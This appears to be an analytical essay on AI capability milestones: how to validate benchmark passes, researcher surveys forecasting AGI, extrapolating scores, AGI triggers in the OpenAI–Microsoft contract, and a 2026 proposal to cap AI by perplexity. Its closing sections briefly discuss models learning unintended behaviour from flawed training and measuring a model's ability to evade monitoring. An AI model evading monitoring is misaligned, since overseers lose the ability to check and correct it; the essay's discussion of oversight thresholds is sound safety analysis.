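An evaluator can start to check what a pass means by changing the test items so that they look different but require the same ability. For example, a mathematics problem could have new names, numbers and wording. People should take both versions, in case the new one is harder. If a machine's score falls from 90% to 60% while people's scores fall from 85% to 82%, about 27 points of the machine's drop come from something other than difficulty, such as memorised answers. The Turing test fails a related check, because changing the persona changed the result far more than changing the model often did.

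Held-out tasks are a stricter check, because the developers have never seen anything like them. After IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged its makers to give it IQ tests that experts would write specially. At the easier level, the makers could add data and algorithms afterwards. At the harder level, the machine would have to organise the information for itself. Ilić and Gignac think modern language models may partly meet the harder condition, because developers know they should not train on the benchmarks. That view is generous, given the signs of ARC material in Gemini's training data. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual for it.

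The evaluator can also check whether the score predicts performance on unrelated tasks. Ho and colleagues modeled the relation between capability and time horizon using about 60% of the models whose horizons METR had measured, then tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This is a good result, but it is partly due to newer models doing better on both measures. Predicting which of two models released in the same month will do better would be a harder test.

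Predicting performance on real work is harder still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from the index with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences between the companies' tasks and METR's may explain part of the discrepancy, but it still shows that a good correlation between benchmarks guarantees little about performance in the workplace.

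The last check is to build a narrow system and give it the same test. Goertzel and Wigmore thought that the only way to find out whether narrow methods could pass a test was for many people to try very hard for a long time. A competition with a large prize encourages this. The tiny specialised model in the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored about 36%, so scoring 30% on that test doesn't require generality, though scoring 95% might. The evaluator should publish the best narrow score beside the human baseline and update it as narrow methods improve.

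## Using milestones to forecast and to decide

A milestone that passes these checks is evidence of what a system can do today. Investors and governments also want to know when systems will reach the next one, and companies that sign contracts or agree on safety limits need an event that triggers their obligations. For all of them, a small change in the definition can matter more than a year of progress in AI.

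### How survey dates depend on the question

Katja Grace and her colleagues have surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. For the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Some questions were about *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others were about the *full automation of labour*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, defines this as the point when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. The instructions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is an advantage.

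Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the respondents predicted that these two events would happen generations apart.

| Survey | Even odds of machines doing every task | Even odds of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before the 774 respondents in 2023 gave a date for full automation, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably choose a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. The forecasts are also unstable, since the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier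 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is hard to justify by one year of evidence.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, varied the threshold and kept the rest of the question the same. In 2018 they asked people at three AI conferences what share of paid human tasks machines could feasibly do. The median answer was 21.5% at the time, with even odds of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50. Respondents therefore expected the rise from 90% to 99% to take as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%. The forecasts also varied by group, with attendees of a conference on human-level AI giving earlier dates than the others.

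The forecasting site Metaculus avoids vague wording by attaching tests to its questions. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system that can pass a text-only Turing test, correctly answer 90% of questions about what a pronoun refers to, reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. A stronger version requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, score highly on a broad knowledge test and on programming problems, and assemble a model car from written instructions.

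These are good operational definitions, but the date depends on whichever criterion is met last. A forecast for the stronger question may largely be a forecast of robot dexterity, which is of little use to someone who thinks physical skill is irrelevant to general intelligence. A system could also be capable of meeting all the criteria long before anyone tests it on a forty-year-old video game.

### How the early milestone forecasts turned out

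The 2016 survey also asked when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones. Several of these forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | About 2022 | Late: most robots still cannot fold laundry |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Early: GPT-4 wrote well enough in 2023 |
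| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition | About 2050 | More than 20 years early |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | About 2059 | Largely met, more than 30 years early |

The milestone in the last entry requires the machine to come up with the theorem as well as prove it. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for years, but in the best-known cases, people had already posed the problem.

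The researchers expected machines to manage laundry about 28 years before the Putnam, but the Putnam came first. Getting the order wrong is a bigger problem for milestones than getting a date wrong. If every forecast had been ten years too late, a reader could have corrected them all once the first few came true. But someone who judged the pace of AI by laundry would have concluded in 2023 that progress was slower than expected, and would have moved the forecast for mathematics later when it should have been earlier.

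### Extending a score in a straight line

A simpler way to forecast a percentage score is to assume it keeps rising at its past rate. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. OpenAI released the two models about 2.4 years apart, so the score rose by 12.5 points a year. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another 3.4 years, and a model would reach 100% in early 2029. Khoja similarly forecasts a 50% chance of a score above 95% by the end of 2028, a few months after this projection passes 95%.

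The line rests on two points, and other reasonable ways of drawing it give very different dates.

| What is extended | Gain per year | Date of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 12.5 points | Early 2029 |
| Total score, without counting GPT-5's gains in vision and hearing | 8.3 points | Late 2030 |
| Fourati's coherence measure (7% to 24%) | 7.1 points | 2036 |
| Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed | None | Never |

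Developers can add image and sound processing only once, so the second row leaves out ten points that GPT-5 gained partly from that addition. The last row shows the most serious difficulty. GPT-5 made no progress over GPT-4 in three domains, which contain 23 of the 43 missing points. The total rose quickly because of gains in other domains, several of which are now close to their maximum scores. If the remaining domains are the hardest, the line will flatten well before 100%.

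The score could also rise sharply. If Khoja and Hiscott are right that memory storage needs a single breakthrough, one new model could gain most of the ten points for memory storage at once, and better memory might raise scores in other domains too. The best ARC-AGI-3 scores rose this suddenly between May and September 2026. A percentage score depends on which marks a designer chose to award, and those marks may not all take equally long to earn.

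Hendrycks and colleagues made a more cautious forecast in October 2025, judging a score of 100% unlikely within a year. They were almost certainly right, because a perfect score requires strength in every domain and Astra still often guessed when it did not know a fact. But a forecast that only rules out a perfect score is easy to get right, and we learn little from it about how fast models are improving. No score has been published for a model newer than GPT-5, so outsiders can't tell whether the leading models are now at 70% or 90%.

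Scales without a maximum, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, avoid the question of when a score will reach 100%, but their trends can still change. The index's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration happened at OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. The scores of Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar factor only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had gotten a year earlier, though many people attribute the later change to AI agents helping to develop AI.

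The two explanations fit the same data but lead to different forecasts. A change of method gives a faster but steady rate of progress, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could keep raising the rate. Choosing between them requires evidence about how the companies achieved their gains, and the index doesn't contain it.

### Contracts that depend on AGI

A milestone used in a contract has to be definite enough to settle what each party owes, whereas a forecaster can give a range of dates. OpenAI and Microsoft spent seven years trying to make AGI work as a contractual trigger.

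The October 2025 agreement that introduced the expert panel also reduced how much depended on the panel's verdict. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI came first. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever was earlier. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. In April 2026 the companies removed AGI from the payment terms too, and set the payments to end in 2030.

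OpenAI and Microsoft had gradually replaced a definition with dates. They don't need a panel to confirm that a date such as 2030 has arrived, and neither company gains by arguing over what intelligence is. But the dates stay fixed however fast AI advances. If OpenAI built a machine in 2027 that could do most human work, it would owe Microsoft payments on the same terms as if progress had stopped. Fixed dates may be acceptable for dividing revenue between two companies, but they would be a poor way to decide when a system has become too dangerous to develop further, because the danger depends on what the system can do.

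### The proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on how far the abilities of superintelligent systems may exceed those of people, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is fair because the proposal gives no number for the threshold, though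 it does suggest what the number should measure.

The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

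log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Suppose a model gives probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛ to three tokens that turn out to be correct. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to this power, which is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0. Developers also call log-perplexity the *pretraining loss*, because pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, consists of reducing it.

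Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most methods in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He published internal OpenAI figures to support this claim. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, and the Chinese journalist 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, report the figures.

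| Log-perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solving mathematical problems that had been open for years |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | New abilities that nobody yet knows how to test |

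Earlier research gives this idea some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed about equally well on a range of tasks when they had the same loss. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value. But the models in the study shared the same training data, model design and method of splitting text into tokens, which competing companies don't.

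The table is also weak as a series of milestones because Pachocki matched the abilities to the numbers afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A developer may be able to forecast when a model will reach 0.70, but can't tell from that forecast what the model will be able to do.

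### Why smooth progress in prediction can mislead

Perplexity is an average over all tokens, and most tokens depend on grammar, common phrases and familiar facts. Suppose one token in a thousand requires a difficult step of reasoning, and a model improves from giving the right token a 10% chance to giving it 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.0022, less than 2% of the difference between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. A large gain in reasoning could therefore barely change the average, while a model that only learned more names and dates might improve its score more.

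Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, because part of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. 杨 reports that Pachocki acknowledges this, and that small improvements near the limit may bring large gains in intelligence. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.65, but only 13% if it were 0.30. So, as with percentages, equal reductions in loss need not mean equal gains in ability.

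The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz points out that they vary with the training data and with how a model divides text into tokens. Two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that OpenAI's own figures may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

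The most serious objection is that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and described loss as an excellent research tool. But he pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, gives his examples. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that GPT-4o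 and o3 also had roughly the same loss, despite the 22-point difference in their scores.

OpenAI's models show the same problem. According to Mowshowitz, their pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5, released during that period, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Anyone using perplexity to track general intelligence would have missed most of the progress from 2023 to 2025.

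Using the measure as a limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look weaker than they are, the opposite of the usual incentive with benchmarks. Kaplan argues that this would be easy, because some changes in training raise the loss without weakening the model. He also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models will learn unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

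In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best public models' capability overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, a strict cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold, especially under a cap, because companies would put more effort into other methods once those were the only way to improve. The slowdown could then be even smaller.

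Kaplan would keep measuring loss but also measure a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring seems the best basis for the first threshold, because Altman and Brockman want that threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A company could use perplexity as a warning that a much stronger model is on its way, but it would still have to test whether its staff could monitor that model.
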